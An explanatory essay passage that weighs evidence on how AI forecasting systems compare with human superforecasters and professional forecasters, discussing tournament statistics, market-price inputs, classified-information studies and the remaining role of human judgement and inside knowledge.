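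The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The table's interval for that season, which is implied by the p-value, extends to a true lead of about six points for either team.

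The spring tournament had 99 shared questions (63 yes-or-no, 27 about quantities and nine multiple-choice), so it could easily have missed a small lead. Scores varied so much between questions that Metaculus would have needed around 1,650 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.25 points. The fall from a 20-point lead in mid-2025 is much more certain, because the intervals for 2026 are far from −20.

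In spring the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win a question, this would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred. The average was still close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

That pattern doesn't prove that the professionals were better. Suppose the professionals give an event a 95% chance and the bots give it 90%. The professionals gain about five points if it happens and lose about 69 if it doesn't. They will win most such questions just by being more confident, but they come out ahead only if such events happen more than about 93% of the time.

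Individual results favour people more clearly. In summer, four professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. We might expect a few of the 274 bots to reach the top by luck, so this is some evidence that the best professionals are still ahead. But in spring, and presumably in summer too, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Each bot worked alone and had an hour and a half. A professional's forecast may therefore reflect much of what the other nine know, which would explain why professionals do better against the bots as individuals than as a team.

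The ten best bots were close to the professionals in summer, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Someone who buys a forecast from an AI system without checking its record can't assume that the system is as good as the best bots.

### Intelligence analysts with secret information

In one well-known comparison, one side did have private information. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team, the Good Judgment Project, from which the company later grew. Its thousands of volunteers worked from public sources. Intelligence analysts with security clearances, who could draw on classified reports, traded on some of the same questions in a separate prediction market.

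Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's best combined forecasts were about 30% more accurate than the prices in the intelligence analysts' prediction market. People often cite this as proof that good forecasters using public news can beat experts who have classified information.

In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued that part of the gap between the analysts and the volunteers came from how each group's forecasts were combined. The analysts' forecasts were combined through a market with few trades, while the volunteers' were combined by an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average further from 50%. When the volunteers traded in a prediction market instead, they did about as well as the analysts.

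Moving the average forecast further from 50% helps when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate, unrelated clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both clues should say about 84%. A market with few traders may similarly fail to use some of the analysts' private information.

If the two groups were about equally good when both used markets, access to classified reports didn't give the analysts a visible advantage. Perhaps the reports added little on these questions, or perhaps the volunteers compensated with better judgement. The analysts who knew the most about a question may also not have traded on that question. Goldstein and colleagues compared the accuracy of each group alone, so their result doesn't show whether including the analysts' forecasts in the algorithm would have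 improved the volunteers' forecasts.

### Human forecasts as inputs to a model

When a person and an AI system are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts can be more accurate than using either alone. If they have the same mean squared error and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either alone. With a correlation of .9, averaging would raise a ForecastBench score of 68.9 to about 69.7. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of .963 between GPT-5 and a group of much weaker human forecasters. With that correlation, the score would rise only to 69.2.

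Whether such a gain is worth having depends on the price. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A government deciding whether to go to war might pay that for a gain of a third of a point, but a shop planning next month's orders wouldn't.

ForecastBench has tested directly what human forecasts do for models. The institute runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus calculates that the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points:

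| What the model did | Typical score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast without seeing the price | 51.5 |
| Forecast after seeing the price | 68.1 |
| Had it simply repeated the price | 70.9 |

These models did little better than forecasting 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. They did far better when they had it, but would have done better still by copying it. The price summarises what many people know, and the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on balance, just as judges and hiring managers did worse on balance when they overrode statistical predictions.

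An earlier experiment also found that models, like the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions, can be worse than a formula at combining someone else's forecast with their own. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. This made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging their original forecasts with the crowd's improved accuracy more.

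These were basic or old models. A system like Cassi's has less to learn from a price, because it searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. Dominus could not tell how far the leading systems relied on prices, because their makers don't publish their prompts. If they do, part of their success on market questions comes from the people who trade in those markets, and replacing all the human forecasters would remove one of the systems' inputs. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence here, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

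The reverse, in which a person uses an AI system's research, is already common. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Some of the Metaculus professionals may have done this too. If so, the summer result compares people using AI with AI alone, and the near-tie suggests that the people added little on average.

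### Is there anything left for judgement to do?

De Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later he had changed his mind. He still thinks models have worse judgement than people, because they haven't learned from living how things usually turn out, but he now thinks this matters less than he had supposed. People often use judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can check how often similar things have happened instead of guessing.

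In one case, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. In another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters would do either for a single question. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Metaculus scores also support it. His account also fits the older research on formulas, which found that much of what experts called judgement was a noisy way of adding up facts.

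He concedes that AI forecasters have faults. They can't open some web pages, they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability, and they miss connections that another forecaster would make. Better software should solve the first problem, and people have the other faults too.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the question, defends human forecasters in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argues that AI does best where data are plentiful, as in weather, sport and finance, and worst on political questions where data are sparse. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told the *New York Times* that when a situation is in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition". That is too strong a description of systems that read the day's news, although they may still misjudge what the news means.

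Good Judgment's best examples concern decisions by the US Federal Reserve. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, traders suddenly bet that the Fed would stop raising interest rates. The Fed had given no sign of stopping, so superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The *Financial Times* later tested an AI system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards and found it about as accurate as the market. According to its output, the system had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment concludes that such a system would have made the same mistake as the traders in 2023.

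It may be right about that system, but examples a company chooses of its own success aren't a fair sample. The same caution applies to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had a mean squared error of 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. (Both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, but a Republican win would have widened the gap.) Superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. One correct view about the national mood could explain all these results, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be. The comparison also didn't include an AI system.

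Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether language models adjust their forecasts when a situation changes. They matched Metaculus questions with news stories to make 1,613 pairs, asked models for a forecast before and after seeing the news, and compared the shift with that of the site's human forecasts. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but not far enough, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

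The models were small and far weaker than those in the 2026 tournaments. Each saw only a short extract from one news story, while the people may have read several, so some of the difference may come from information rather than reasoning. The finding also fits poorly with Good Judgment's complaint that AI systems overreact. Forecasters need to know which news to ignore, and neither piece of evidence tests whether the best current systems can do this.

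A clearer gap may remain on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander reports that about a year before November 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Researchers in the field thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters. People making decisions need conditional forecasts most, but these are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. To get round this, the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

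Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. Combining the human and AI forecasts would not have helped here, since both were too low.

Someone also has to decide what to ask. A minister who wants to know whether an alliance will hold must turn that into questions with dates and checkable answers. Forecasters in tournaments skip this step because the organisers write the questions. Good Judgment uses AI systems to suggest questions, but the minister still has to say which outcomes would change the decision. People who only read an AI system's answer also miss the benefits of working through a forecast. Harford says the process makes experts and decision-makers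 think about the future together, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

Inside knowledge is the strongest reason to keep asking certain people, and the 2026 tournaments hardly test it. Superforecasters and professionals are generalists with no more access to a cabinet meeting than a bot has, so a bot that ties with them may well replace them on questions about public events. But an official who was at the meeting may know that the minister intends to resign on Friday, even if that official is a poor forecaster overall. A bot can't find this out by searching until somebody leaks it.
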